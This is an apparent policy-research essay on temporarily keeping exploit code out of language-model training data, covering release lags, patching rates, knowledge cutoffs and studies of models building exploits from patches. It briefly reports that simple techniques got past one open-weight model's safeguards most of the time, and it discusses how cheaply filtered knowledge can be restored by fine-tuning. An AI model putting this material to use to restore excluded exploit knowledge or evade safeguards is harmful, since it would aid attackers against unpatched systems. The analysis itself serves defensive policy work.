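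Restoring the documents late may also work less well than including them from the start. *The Finetuner's Fallacy* (2026) found that models trained on specialist text early in pretraining kept an advantage over those trained on it only later, however much earlier training text the researchers replayed. The loss might be small for exploit code, since the model would have trained on plenty of similar material early on.

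Estimates of how much training it takes to restore filtered knowledge vary enormously. Glarou and Jaggi removed medical documents from the training data of a model with about a billion parameters, then fine-tuned it on medical papers. It needed only about 100,000 tokens to predict such papers as well as an unfiltered model. When they filtered individual tokens instead of whole documents, it needed 230,000. The models in *Deep Ignorance* resisted 300 million tokens of fine-tuning. The studies used different models, subjects and tests. A model probably needs less training to pick up the vocabulary and style of medical papers than to answer questions about particular facts. Restoring exploit code means teaching particular details, so the lower figures probably underestimate the training it would take.

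Glarou and Jaggi also tried to make the knowledge harder to restore. During pretraining, they regularly adjusted the model to make it worse at predicting some of the removed documents. Restoring the knowledge then took about 2.1 million tokens of fine-tuning, 20 times as much as after document filtering alone. That is useful for a permanent exclusion, but a temporary one would take more fine-tuning to reverse.

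If the developer can restore the exploit code with little training, so can anyone else who has the model's parameters and the documents. The public archives supply the code for free, and a few recent exploits are much less material to teach than a whole field of medicine, so retraining may be less expensive for an adversary than Rathi and Radford expect. An attacker could therefore restore the code in an open-weight model before the exclusion ends, whereas the developer of a closed model controls the parameters and can decide when to put the code back.

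## Does the exclusion still matter by the time the model is in use?

Between the data freeze and a model's release, owners have more time to patch the systems that the excluded exploits target. If the share of those systems still unpatched at release is below the exclusion threshold, the model lacks code that might have been useful and that the developer's rule would no longer exclude.

### Release lags of nine models

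| Model | Weights | Stated cutoff | Release | Release lag, L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Closed | May 2026 | 23 July 2026 | 53 days |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Closed | June 2026 | 1 September 2026 | 63 days |
| Apertus 1.5 | Open | 28 April 2026 | 14 July 2026 | 77 days |
| GPT-5.2 | Closed | 31 August 2025 | 11 December 2025 | 102 days |
| GPT-6 Astra | Closed | 30 April 2026 | 3 September 2026 | 126 days |
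| Claude Fable 5 | Closed | January 2026 | 9 June 2026 | 129 days |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Closed | March 2026 | 2 September 2026 | 155 days |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | Closed | 30 September 2024 | 19 November 2025 | 415 days |
| Gemma 4 | Open | January 2025 | 2 April 2026 | 426 days |

When a developer gives only the month of the cutoff, L starts on the last day of that month, so the real lag could be up to 30 days longer.

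The dates for the Claude models come from Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5* and *Claude Fable 5.1*, except the day Opus 5 went on the EU market, which comes from Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026). The dates for Apertus, a Swiss model, come from the Swiss National AI Institute's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026). The cutoffs for Google's two models come from Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.8 Flash* and from NVIDIA, which hosts Gemma 4. Their release dates are taken from Google DeepMind's *Model cards*, so they would be too late if Google revised a card after the release.

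eWeek's *OpenAI Launches GPT-5.2 ‘Garlic’ with 400K Context Window for Enterprise Coding* gives GPT-5.2's cutoff, and a reseller's listing, OhMyGPT's *gpt-5.2*, gives its release date. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gives that model's cutoff. Safety testing accounts for part of the lag between GPT-6 Astra's cutoff and its release. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that OpenAI slowed the release to add tests after deciding that the model's hacking abilities could reach the "critical" level in its safety framework.

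The lag of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max has a different cause. *Patch-to-PoC* (Pu, Li and colleagues, 2026), which used the model to reproduce flaws in the Linux kernel, gives the model's cutoff as 30 September 2024. OpenAI built the model on an update to an existing reasoning model, according to its *Building more with GPT‑5.1‑Codex‑Max* (2025). Much of the 415 days therefore probably passed before OpenAI began work on this version.

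After release, a leading closed model usually stays in use for about a year or more. Anthropic has promised not to retire Fable 5.1 before 1 September 2027. AWS's *GPT-6 Astra* gives 8 September 2027 as the earliest date Amazon's cloud service will drop that model. On those dates, going by the stated cutoffs, the models' newest training data will be 428 and 496 days old, respectively. Some models are retired sooner. LLM Reference's *GPT-5.1 Codex Max* lists that model as retired on 23 July 2026, 246 days after its release. Open-weight models have no retirement date, since anyone can keep a copy.

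### New releases with old data

Developers release models far more often than they collect a new set of training documents. The cutoffs in Anthropic's *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?*, Anthropic's *Models overview* and a later Anthropic list show 12 models with only four cutoffs between them:

| Stated cutoff | Claude models |
|---|---|
| August 2025 | Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6 |
| January 2026 | Opus 4.7, Opus 4.8, Sonnet 5, Fable 5 |
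| May 2026 | Opus 5 |
| June 2026 | Fable 5.1, Fable 5.2, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5, Haiku 5.5 |

A developer decides what to exclude each time it assembles training documents, and Anthropic's cutoffs suggest that it did so about four times in ten months. The cutoffs don't show how many models it pretrained from scratch, because a company can train a small model and a large one on the same documents, or train an older model further on newer text, but this uncertainty matters little for the exclusion rule.

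A reasonable guess is that leading developers pretrain a new base model once or twice a year and update the existing one every few weeks or months. The OpenAI cutoffs in the first table are 11 and 8 months apart. Between cutoff changes, the company releases updates such as GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6.1 Terra, which OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* lists alongside Astra. Google DeepMind's cards for Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 4 Argon are almost 11 months apart, and it published cards for seven or so updates between them, the last three about three weeks apart. DeepSeek's *Transparency* dates two open-weight models, V3.2 and V4, to December 2025 and April 2026, although the version numbers don't show whether V4 has a new base model.

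An excluded document therefore has to wait for the next data collection, which may come long after its exclusion ends. Suppose a flaw had been disclosed on 30 September 2024 and OpenAI had excluded its exploit code that day for 101 days. The exclusion would have ended on 9 January 2025. If GPT-5.2 was the next model with newer data, the code would have reached users on 11 December 2025, 336 days after the exclusion ended.

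### A cutoff is not the age of the data

Anthropic publishes two kinds of cutoff. The "reliable" cutoff is the date up to which a model's knowledge is most extensive and dependable, and the training data cutoff is when the data end. For Haiku 4.5, these are February 2025 and July 2025, so its training data could include an exploit from May 2025, three months after its reliable cutoff.

Some training data may be newer than even the later date. Opus 5 has a reliable cutoff of May 2026, but according to its public summary, Anthropic collected some of the training data as late as July, the month of the release. Anthropic's web crawler was also collecting pages until July. The summary doesn't show which stage of training used the latest pages, or whether any of them contained exploit code.

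Other data are much older than the cutoff suggests. Gemini 3.8 Flash has a cutoff of March 2026, but Google DeepMind warns that its knowledge of some subjects may end in January 2025, as in the rest of the Gemini 3 family. The lag for those subjects would then be 579 days instead of 155. Apertus 1.5 has a cutoff of April 2026 but reuses several collections unchanged from the first Apertus, including one of educational source code. The lag for an exploit in that collection should be counted from the earlier model's data freeze.

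A cutoff given only as a month is also too vague for a rule measured in days. Xiao and colleagues tested Claude models on Windows flaws from January and February 2026, which they describe as later than every tested model's cutoff. Anthropic's help page gives January 2026 as the cutoff for two of those models, Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. Both statements can be true if the data ended early in the month, since Microsoft's regular January patches came out on the 13th. Asking the model does not settle the date, because models are unreliable sources for their own cutoffs, according to a warning from the Qwen maintainers cited in *LLM Knowledge Cutoff Dates* (2026), a compilation of published dates.

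EU law now produces somewhat better records. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) sets a minimum for what developers must disclose, including the latest date on which they collected data. Enforcement began on 2 August 2026. AIAL's *GPAI Training Transparency*, a project that grades these summaries, found 80 of them but could not find one for another 46 models that seem to need one. Outsiders also can't tell from a single date for the whole model when the developer last collected source code. The developer knows this and can apply the rule to each collection separately, but outsiders can't check the result.

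### The window has to be longer than the lag

Let a be the age of a vulnerability on the day of the freeze, in days from the starting date. The rule excludes its exploit code if a is less than the exclusion window, W. On the day of release the vulnerability is a + L days old, so

> days of exclusion left at release = W − L − a.

If the result is negative, the exclusion ended before anyone could use the model. Because a cannot be negative, an exclusion has at most W − L days left, so the rule can protect someone only if W is greater than L.

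In practice, the condition is slightly stricter, because the filter has nothing to exclude until someone publishes exploit code. If that takes d days, the youngest flaw the filter can affect is already d days old at the freeze, so W has to be greater than L + d. For serious flaws in CISA's catalogue with public exploit code, the median delay was 12 days.

GPT-5.1-Codex-Max shows how much depends on W. The next table shows when the last exclusion would have ended if OpenAI had applied the rule on 30 September 2024, ignoring d:

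| Basis for W | W | Last exclusion ends | Compared with release |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% threshold, two-part curve | 101 days | 9 January 2025 | 314 days before |
| 10% threshold, measured by Qualys | About 270 days | 27 June 2025 | 145 days before |
| 10% threshold, half-life of 159 days | About 528 days | 12 March 2026 | 113 days after |
| 5% threshold, if 9% of systems never get the patch | No end | Never | Never |

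With the first two windows, the filter would not have improved security. With the 528-day window, it would have helped only with flaws disclosed after 9 June 2024. If researchers disclose flaws at a steady rate, those make up about 21% of what the filter excluded. That protection would have ended 133 days before the model was retired.

The last row passes the test only because its window never ends.

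Newer models have much shorter lags, so the rule matters more for them. The next table uses the two windows from Qualys's measurements for the year to October 2025. Both windows start at CISA's listing rather than at the patch.

| Model | L | Longest exclusion left at release, 20% threshold (W = 97) | Longest exclusion left at release, 10% threshold (W = 270) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 53 days | 44 days | 217 days |
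| Claude Fable 5.1 | 63 days | 34 days | 207 days |
| Apertus 1.5 | 77 days | 20 days | 193 days |
| GPT-5.2 | 102 days | None | 168 days |
| GPT-6 Astra | 126 days | None | 144 days |
| Claude Fable 5 | 129 days | None | 141 days |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 155 days | None | 115 days |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 415 days | None | None |
| Gemma 4 | 426 days | None | None |

A 20% threshold is therefore nearly useless with the lags of 2026, but a 10% threshold is useful for most of the newer models. The type of product matters at least as much. If the open share kept halving at the rates Cyentia found, every 36 days for Microsoft systems and every 369 days for network appliances, a 10% threshold would give windows of 120 and 1,226 days. For GPT-6 Astra, the Microsoft exclusions would have ended six days before release, while those for network appliances could outlast the model. Real curves flatten,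 so both estimates are probably too short, but network appliances do stay unpatched much longer than Microsoft systems.

With a two-month lag, a model can also be in use by the time a major attack begins. The WannaCry worm struck in 2017, 59 days after Microsoft's patch, according to Xiao and colleagues. If a developer had frozen a model's data on the day of that patch and released the model after the same lag as Opus 5, it would have been in use for six days when the worm appeared. With a 415-day lag, it would have come out almost a year after the attack.

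### Flaws disclosed after the freeze

Whether or not its developer filters anything, a model has no training data about flaws not yet disclosed at its cutoff. Java4Shell became public in November 2026, so Fable 5.2, which has a June cutoff, was trained on no exploit code for it. On 5 December 2026, the model's newest training data were 158 days old.

The training data freeze already excludes exploit code for flaws made public after it, without extra work or a classifier. These are the newest flaws, which also have the most unpatched targets. Deliberate exclusion adds only the flaws that were public by the freeze and are still above the threshold when someone uses the model.

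The size of that addition is easy to estimate if flaws appear at a steady rate. On a day τ days after release, the flaws above the threshold are those between 0 and W days old. Those less than L + τ days old came after the freeze. The filter accounts for the rest, a share of

> (W − L − τ)/W,

or zero once L + τ exceeds W. For GPT-6 Astra with W = 270, the share is 53% on the day of release and zero after 144 days. Averaged over the first year, it is about 11%. In other words, on an average day in that year, the model would lack exploit code for about nine in ten of the still-exposed flaws simply because they are new. For Fable 5.1, with its shorter lag, the filter's average share is about 22%. The recent surge in disclosures pushes both figures down, since new flaws now outnumber older ones by more than a steady rate implies.

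### Embargoes and training times

On 28 April 2026, Jeremy Stanley, who helps run open-source projects, wrote on the oss-security mailing list that discussing an embargoed flaw with a language model might later make the flaw easier for other users to find, since companies that run these models are known to train on users' conversations. Stanley asked how long that would take and whether shorter embargoes would help, and was tempted to stop using embargoes for flaws found with a language model.

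Dahlman replied that the lists' 14-day limit is far shorter than the training period of a large model, and that even a 90-day embargo is probably too short for this to be the main concern. Dahlman worried more about people leaking the details and about AI coding tools that read files without permission. Dropping the embargo would not get anything fixed sooner.

All nine release lags are much longer than 14 days, which supports the first comparison. The second is less secure, because 90 days is longer than the lags of Opus 5, Fable 5.1 and Apertus 1.5. Conversations may also enter at a later stage of training than web pages. According to Anthropic's summary for Opus 5, training may use chats and coding sessions if users allow it, and some of the model's data date from the month of its release. Apertus uses no data from users.

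An embargo shorter than the lag is safe from this kind of leak, because the fix is public before any model trained on the conversation is in use. An exclusion, by contrast, is useful only if it lasts longer than the lag. As lags shrink, embargoes therefore become a little riskier and exclusions a little more worthwhile.

### Excluding too much is the usual mistake

A decision made at the freeze affects the model for its whole service life, but owners keep patching during that time, so the model typically ends up lacking code that would have become acceptable to include. With a 270-day window, about 47% of what the rule excluded from GPT-6 Astra would have fallen below the threshold by the day of release, and the last exclusion would end on 25 January 2027. AWS will offer the model for at least 226 days after that.

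The opposite mistake, admitting code whose target later becomes more exposed, cannot happen if the share of systems left unpatched only falls. An outdated decision is therefore fairly safe. It leaves out some knowledge that could have helped programmers and defenders, but it doesn't give attackers anything new.

The lag also protects a developer against errors in measuring W. A developer who relied on Qualys's figures for the year to October 2024 would have used 166 days for a 10% threshold, but the next year's figure was 270. Code for flaws between 166 and 270 days old at the freeze would wrongly have entered the training data. With a lag of 126 days, those flaws would be between 292 and 396 days old at release, which is past 270 days and so below the 10% threshold.

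Exposure can rise again, however, and attackers sometimes turn to a flaw very late. On 3 February 2026, CISA listed the 2019 flaw in FreePBX and the 2021 flaw in GitLab as exploited. The training data for Fable 5 end in January 2026, and the model came out four months after the listing. Even a fixed three-year delay would have let any public exploit code for both flaws into that data. The open share may not have risen in either case.

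A patch can also fail if a small change to the old exploit defeats it. Nearly every system is then exposed again, including those of owners who patched promptly. When the failure is discovered within weeks, as it was for Log4j, the exploit code is usually still excluded from training data. A failure discovered a year later is more dangerous because a model may already have been trained on the code.

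Some patches reach users late. Programmers fix the main version of the Linux kernel first, and the makers of Ubuntu, Android and other systems then have to adapt each fix to their own versions. According to Pu and colleagues, this often takes dozens of days, and some fixes remain missing for more than half a year because someone overlooked them. A 180-day delay that starts with the first patch would end before some users could install the fix.

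Programmers occasionally bring back an old flaw by undoing a fix or copying outdated code. If they fixed a flaw in version 4 of a product and reintroduced it in version 6, the owners who update soonest would be exposed first. A count based on the machines that were vulnerable on the original starting date would not include these owners' machines. The sensible response is to treat the reintroduced flaw as a new vulnerability and restart its exclusion window, but that helps only models whose training data are not yet frozen. For a closed model already in use, the developer would have to change the model's safeguards.

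### Judging exposure at the expected release date

The developer could forecast the open share instead of using its value on the day of the freeze:

> Exclude a document if it contains exploit code for a vulnerability v whose forecast open share on the expected release date is above θ.

This shortens the window at the freeze from W to W − L. For GPT-6 Astra with a 10% threshold, the developer would exclude code only for flaws from the last 144 days before the freeze, instead of the last 270. If the forecast is right, the model is no more dangerous on release day than it would be with the full window, and it is trained on more useful material. If W is shorter than L, the developer can skip the filter.

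The forecast removes the safety margin, though. Suppose the developer again assumes a window of 166 days when the true figure is 270. With a 126-day lag, the filter would exclude code only for flaws from the last 40 days. Code for flaws between 40 and 144 days old, a span of more than three months, would enter the training data and still be above the threshold at release. The same error was harmless under the original rule.

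Release dates are also uncertain, but this matters less because a delay, such as OpenAI's extra testing of Astra, gives owners more time to patch. Only an unexpectedly early release would leave the model trained on exploits that still work against too many systems. A cautious developer could base its forecast on the slowest plausible patching curve and the earliest plausible release date, which would let it include some of the excluded material while keeping some safety margin.

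A developer could also judge exposure over the model's whole service life. If a flaw with a half-life of 159 days were disclosed on the day of Fable 5.1's freeze, about 76% of systems would be open at release and 15% at the earliest retirement date, with an average of 38% over that period. With a 50% threshold, the developer would exclude the code based on the release-date figure but admit it based on the average. The release date is the safer choice because a simple average gives the first week, when most targets are open, the same weight as the last.

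### Shorter lags and later data

With a 270-day window, cutting the lag from 126 to 63 days raises the share of exclusions still in force at release from 53% to 77%. This doesn't make the model safer, because the shorter lag brings in two more months of recent documents, including exploit code that the filter then has to remove. Rushing a release could also cut into safety testing. Developers whose lags are already short have more reason to use the rule, but it isn't a reason to shorten them.

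Applying the rule to later training stages is more promising. Developers often add newer or more specialised text after the main pretraining run, close to release. If Opus 5 was trained on any pages that Anthropic's crawler collected in July 2026, it was released at most 22 days after they were collected. An exploit published on 1 July for a flaw disclosed that day would still have 75 days of a 97-day exclusion left at release. Even a 20% threshold would offer some protection at this stage. The datasets are also likely to be smaller, so a developer could use a slower, more accurate detector.

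A developer could therefore set a separate decision date and lag for each collection. Code collections frozen a year or more before release would need a filter only for slowly patched products such as network appliances. Web pages from the final weeks, along with any user conversations and coding sessions, would need the strictest version of the rule. The developer could apply the rule again whenever it updates an existing model with new documents.

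### Open-weight models

The developer of an open-weight model cannot add safeguards to every copy if attackers revive an old flaw or a patch fails. This is a reason to keep the safety margin, by judging exposure at the freeze instead of forecasting it, and to set a lower threshold. The model's permanence strengthens the case only because it leaves more time for a revived flaw or failed patch. If exposure only falls, an exclusion has no further benefit after its window ends, whether the model remains in use for one year or ten.

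A lower threshold would also require defenders who use downloaded copies to supply the missing code themselves, a problem that doesn't arise with closed models.

For an open-weight model with a lag like Gemma 4's 426 days, the threshold would have to be very low to make any difference. In Qualys's data for the year to October 2024, even a 5% threshold gave a window only slightly longer than a year, which would probably have ended before the lag did. The rule would have mattered much more for Apertus 1.5, because its 77-day lag would have left up to 193 days of an exclusion with a 10% threshold, at least for code in the collections that its developers had refreshed.

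## What can attackers and defenders do with a model that never saw the exploit?

Keeping exploit code out of training data protects people only if it makes the model less useful to attackers. Nobody seems to have run the training experiment suggested earlier, but knowledge cutoffs provide a natural experiment. A model's training data may include exploits for flaws disclosed before its cutoff, but not for later ones. If researchers test a model on both groups without internet access, the difference in success roughly shows how much the documents about the earlier flaws helped.

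### Before and after the cutoff

Pu and colleagues made the largest comparison of this kind, using 100 flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. The flaws all came from KernelCTF, a Google programme that pays researchers to demonstrate working exploits. For each flaw, a model received the patch and a test machine with the unpatched kernel, and tried to write a proof of concept that crashed the kernel. The stronger setting used GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and the weaker one used GPT-5.1 Codex, both with a knowledge cutoff of 30 September 2024.

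In *SEC-bench*, Lee, Zhang and colleagues (2025) made a much smaller comparison with two older models and flaws in open-source C and C++ programs. They picked 15 flaws from each side of the cutoff and asked the models to either trigger or patch each one.

| Task | Model | Before the cutoff | After the cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger a Linux kernel flaw | GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 34 of 58 (58.6%) | 22 of 42 (52.4%) |
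| Trigger a Linux kernel flaw | GPT-5.1 Codex | 28 of 58 (48.3%) | 19 of 42 (45.2%) |
| Trigger a flaw in a C or C++ program | GPT-4o | 1 of 15 | 0 of 15 |
| Trigger a flaw in a C or C++ program | Claude 3 Haiku | 0 of 15 | 0 of 15 |
| Patch a flaw in a C or C++ program | GPT-4o | 5 of 15 | 6 of 15 |
| Patch a flaw in a C or C++ program | Claude 3 Haiku | 3 of 15 | 2 of 15 |

Both models in the kernel study did slightly better on the older flaws, but chance could easily explain the gaps. The p-values were 0.55 for the stronger setting and 0.84 for the weaker one, so gaps at least this large would each appear more than half the time even if the cutoff made no difference. When Pu and colleagues reran the stronger setting on all 100 flaws, 18 results switched between success and failure.

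A model that had memorised an exploit would probably get it right on the first try. The two models succeeded on the first try 16 times between them, and six of those successes (38%) were on flaws patched after the cutoff. Such flaws made up a similar share of the whole set (42%), so there is little sign of memorised code here either.

Success depended far more on the kind of flaw than on its date. The stronger setting succeeded on 64.5% of ordinary flaws but only 29.2% of those that depend on the exact timing of events in the kernel.

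The SEC-bench comparison adds very little. The models triggered a flaw once in 60 attempts, so they could hardly have done worse after the cutoff. In the patching task, they succeeded in 8 of 30 attempts on each side of the cutoff. Lee and colleagues report no significant difference overall (p = 0.27).

### What these comparisons could miss

A nonsignificant result does not prove that training on exploits makes no difference. In the kernel study, the stronger setting did 6 percentage points better on the older flaws, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 14 points worse to 26 points better. A comparison of this size has an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of about 28 points. To detect a 6-point difference that reliably, researchers would need roughly 1,000 flaws on each side of the cutoff.

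The dates also don't show which exploits were in the training data. KernelCTF publishes write-ups and exploit code for many, but not all, of its flaws, and only after giving people time to install the fix. Some of the code for flaws patched in mid-2024 may therefore have appeared after the cutoff. Public exploit code is much rarer for vulnerabilities in general. Lee and colleagues cite a count of 75,807 CVEs, of which 4.2% had public code within a year.

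This weakens the comparison. Suppose the training data contained exploits for half of the 58 older flaws, and each exploit raised the model's chance of success on that flaw by 20 percentage points. The success rate across all 58 would rise by only 10 points, which is probably too small to detect in a study of 100 flaws.

For flaws disclosed after the cutoff, the model lacks the advisories, the patch and all public discussion as well as the exploit code. The proposed rule would remove only the exploit code, so it should cause a smaller loss than the cutoff does. In the kernel study, however, the models did get the patch in every case.

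The kernel study gives a very rough proxy for r, defined earlier as the fraction of attacks that would happen only because a model had learned the exploit code. Taken at face value, the 6-point gap means about 11% of the stronger setting's successes on older flaws depended on its training data. The confidence interval allows anything from zero to more than 40%, and r should be lower than this proxy because attackers can also download the code.

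Crashing a kernel is only the first stage of writing an exploit. Taking control of the system is harder, and a memorised exploit might help more at that stage.

### Exploits built from patches

Xiao and colleagues tested that harder stage by giving several Claude models patches for Firefox and Windows, with Anthropic's safeguards turned off and no internet access. The strongest was Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic offered only to selected partners.

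For Firefox, the models received the change to the source code, but not the test that Mozilla had added with it. For Windows, whose source code is secret, they received the compiled software before and after the patch, along with Microsoft's short advisory. Each model had three tries at each flaw.

| Model | Firefox flaws triggered (of 18) | Firefox exploits | Windows flaws triggered (of 21) | Windows exploits |
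|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 14 | 8 | 18 | 8 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 11 | 2 | 15 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Not given | 1 | 13 | 0 |

Mythos Preview produced its first Firefox exploit in just under an hour and all eight in about 12 hours. Its eight Windows exploits, which gave an ordinary user full control of the machine, cost $15,700 in total, or about $2,000 each.

The Windows experiment is the best available test of the exclusion, because it puts models in almost exactly the position the rule would. Xiao and colleagues chose flaws from January and February 2026. Some models' training data may have run into January, so it could have included at most two or three weeks of public exploit code for the January flaws and none for the February ones. The models had only the patch and the advisory, which the rule would allow, and Mythos Preview still built exploits for 8 of the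 21 flaws.

Excluding exploit code from training data starts to matter only when someone publishes the code. A model that builds its own exploit within hours of a patch could also have one before there is anything to exclude.

Excluding exploit code could help more with weaker models. Opus 4.8 triggered 15 of the 21 Windows flaws but could not turn any into control of the machine, although it came close several times. An exploit remembered from training might have supplied the missing steps. Nobody has tested this, and fewer models remain at that level. Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, triggered 2 of the 18 Firefox flaws, while Opus 4.8 triggered 11 about half a year later.

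The experiments were easier than real attacks in some ways. The Firefox tests used only the part of the browser that executes web pages' code. The Windows exploits work only for someone who already has an account on the machine. Xiao and colleagues point out that attackers also have to find targets and avoid detection. But those steps are just as hard for an attacker whose model has learned the published exploit.

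### A model that anyone can download

Mythos Preview did not stay unusual for long. GLM-5.3 is an open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, known abroad as Z.ai. In August 2026 the company said it would hold back the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen its security controls because the model was so good at finding and exploiting flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026).

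Anthropic then tested GLM-5.3, and Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) conclude in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that it can build complete exploits on its own, as Mythos Preview can. Blanco (2026) reports in *GLM-5.3* that it succeeded in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Mythos Preview. Simple techniques got around GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time.

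Its predecessor, GLM-5.2, was much weaker. CAISI (2026), the US government's centre for evaluating AI models, rated GLM-5.2's cyber capabilities as similar to those of Claude Opus 4.6, which had produced one Firefox exploit in Anthropic's experiment. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) put GLM-5.2 four to seven months behind the best closed models. For open-weight models released between January and September 2025, the gap had been six to ten months.

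On a benchmark of 869 exploit-writing tasks with a six-hour limit, GLM-5.2 solved 39 and GLM-5.3 solved 130. Z.ai's model card, *GLM-5.3*, attributes every gain over GLM-5.2 to post-training, the stage after pretraining in which a developer teaches a model to follow instructions and carry out tasks. This matters for the exclusion because the two models share the same base, and therefore the same pretraining data.

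A filter on pretraining data would not have removed whatever caused that jump, though pretraining may have supplied knowledge that post-training drew out. The card doesn't list the contents of the post-training data. If they included recent exploits, the rule would have to cover that stage too. But Z.ai describes the improvement as a side effect of scaling up post-training, and says it developed faster than expected. A company that trains a model to program better may therefore also make it better at writing exploits, whatever it leaves out of pretraining.

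GLM-5.3 became available about five months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026. With the latest Qualys measurements, a 10% exclusion threshold gave a window of about 270 days. Exploit code for a flaw disclosed on the day of Anthropic's announcement would still be excluded at the end of the year, four months after anyone could download a model that builds comparable exploits by itself. More generally, Lbath and colleagues found that open-weight models follow closed ones within months at finding flaws and proving they are real.

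So far, there is little public evidence of damage from GLM-5.3. Blanco cites the AI researcher Nathan Lambert, who pointed out on 6 October, more than a month after the weights came out, that nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to the model. This is only weak reassurance, because an attacker who runs a downloaded model leaves no record with its developer. The lack of attributed attacks does fit the finding by Lbath and colleagues that the time from disclosure to attack has barely changed.

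### Where exploit data did help

Training on exploits can make a small model better at writing them. In the Cisco study *CVE-Conditioned Exploit Generation with LLMs*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter model on exploits for more than 4,500 CVEs. A stronger model had first cleaned up and rewritten the exploits and added explanations of the reasoning behind them.

They then tested the small model on 68 other vulnerabilities. For the 46 that let an attacker run code remotely, its average score rose from 6.58 to 9.38 out of 26, a gain of 42.5%. For the other 22, which let an attacker read files outside the permitted folder, the score fell from 13.53 to 10.18.

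Another language model gave these scores by comparing each answer with a published exploit, and nobody ran the code. About two-fifths of the gain came from better documentation, avoiding harmful side effects and safeguards against misuse, which matter little to an attacker. Accuracy in targeting the flaw rose only from 0.77 to 1.03 out of 5. Choosing a bigger model helped more than the extra training did, since a related model with 30 billion parameters scored 10.44 without that training.

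More important for the exclusion, the training exploits targeted different vulnerabilities from those in the test. The small model could not have improved by remembering the right answers, so it must have learned something more general about writing exploits, or at least about what a good one looks like. The time-limited rule barely limits that kind of learning, because it admits older exploits. The Cisco results therefore support permanently excluding all exploit code better than they support delaying recent code.

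Chen and colleagues also varied how much information about each vulnerability they included in the prompt. All 17 models did better with more information. Adding the technical details from the US National Vulnerability Database to the CVE's number and description helped most, and further documents helped less and less.

An experiment from 2024 had a similar result. Researchers gave GPT-4 tools, including web search, and asked it to exploit 15 known vulnerabilities in a test environment. It needed the CVE description to do well. The rule would leave such descriptions in the training data, and anyone can paste one into a prompt. Today's models are far more capable, but even with GPT-4, information supplied during the task could make up for what the model didn't know.

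### Who would still be worse off?

Excluding exploit code from training data only stops a model from recalling particular exploits, so it makes a difference when the model cannot write the exploit itself and the user does not supply the published code.

Web search makes this combination rare. An exploit can appear in a model's search results the day it is published, while the shortest release lag among the nine models compared earlier was 53 days. Once the code is in the prompt, the model can work with it without having seen it in training, as the filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* did with biology abstracts.

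None of the studies here measured how much search helps with exploits, because their designers tried to stop the models from searching. Pu and colleagues blocked internet access and told the models not to look for existing proofs of concept. Z.ai limited GLM-5.3's connections to a short list of sites needed to install software, to stop it from cheating. Researchers evidently expect a model with search to find the answer. The experiments therefore tested models under the conditions in which excluding exploit code from training should hinder them most, yet the strong models still did well.

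That leaves people with little expertise who use a small model without search. They might know that a company runs a certain product but not which flaws it has, or they might have found an exploit but can't get it to work. The second problem is common. Lee and colleagues cite research in which nearly 40% of vulnerability reports had no working proof of concept or needed manual repairs, and other work that found hundreds of fake or malicious proofs of concept on GitHub. But a model trained on those files would also have learned from the broken and fake ones.

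Attackers in this group can also get around the exclusion easily, because the internet connection they need to reach most of their targets lets them download the exploit or switch to a better model. The exclusion would probably stop some of the least determined attackers and delay others slightly.

Excluding exploit code might do more for firewalls, routers and VPN gateways, which neither the before-and-after comparisons nor Anthropic's experiment included. Their patches may be hard to obtain, and the model may know little about the software inside them. Linux and Firefox, by contrast, are open source, and Windows is among the most studied software in the world. Exclusions would also last longest for network devices, because they are patched slowly. If recalling a published exploit is ever much easier than rebuilding it from a patch, that is likely to be true of these devices. Repeating Anthropic's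 experiment with network equipment would be more informative than repeating it with browsers.

### What defenders would lose

Defenders use exploit code too, often in the same weeks as attackers. They turn it into rules that detect attacks, run it against their own systems to check whether a patch worked, and use it to decide which flaws to fix first. Pu and colleagues add that a working proof of concept helps establish which versions of a program are vulnerable.

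Much of this work is done before the exclusion could affect it. The median delay between exploit code and the first detection rule is 22 days, as mentioned at the start. That is shorter than all nine release lags, so most of those rules would exist before any model trained on the code was in use. Rule writers have to put the new exploit in the prompt whether or not the developer filters the training data.

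Testing a patch depends more on having the exploit than on having a model that remembers it. SEC-bench counted a model's patch as successful only if the original proof of concept no longer worked. The researchers gave the model that proof of concept, as a company's own security team could.

A model that can build exploits may help defenders decide what to fix first more than one that recalls known exploits. Microsoft had rated 14 of the 21 Windows flaws in Anthropic's experiment as less likely or unlikely to be exploited. Without needing a published exploit, Mythos Preview triggered 13 of those 14 and built a full exploit for one rated "unlikely". A defender who relied on the ratings might have left that flaw for last.

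Defenders have also used Mythos Preview to look for unreported flaws. According to Fasano and colleagues, Anthropic's partners found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software with it. An unknown flaw has no published exploit for a model to learn from, so excluding exploit code can have little effect on this work.

Al Haddad, Ikram and colleagues found that models judged vulnerabilities from after their training cutoffs slightly better than earlier ones. They presented the result in *A Temporal Paradox in Software Vulnerability Prioritization* at a security workshop in February 2026. The study gave three older, inexpensive models information about 384 vulnerabilities, half from before all the models' cutoffs and half from after. The models answered four questions that help an organisation set priorities, such as whether attackers were already using the flaw and how much damage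 it could do.

The average F1 score was 0.393 for the earlier vulnerabilities and 0.437 for the later ones. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and falls when a model applies a wrong label or misses one that applies. Al Haddad and colleagues suggest that outdated and conflicting reports in the training data made the models less accurate on the earlier vulnerabilities, and that the models relied on the information in the prompt for the later ones.

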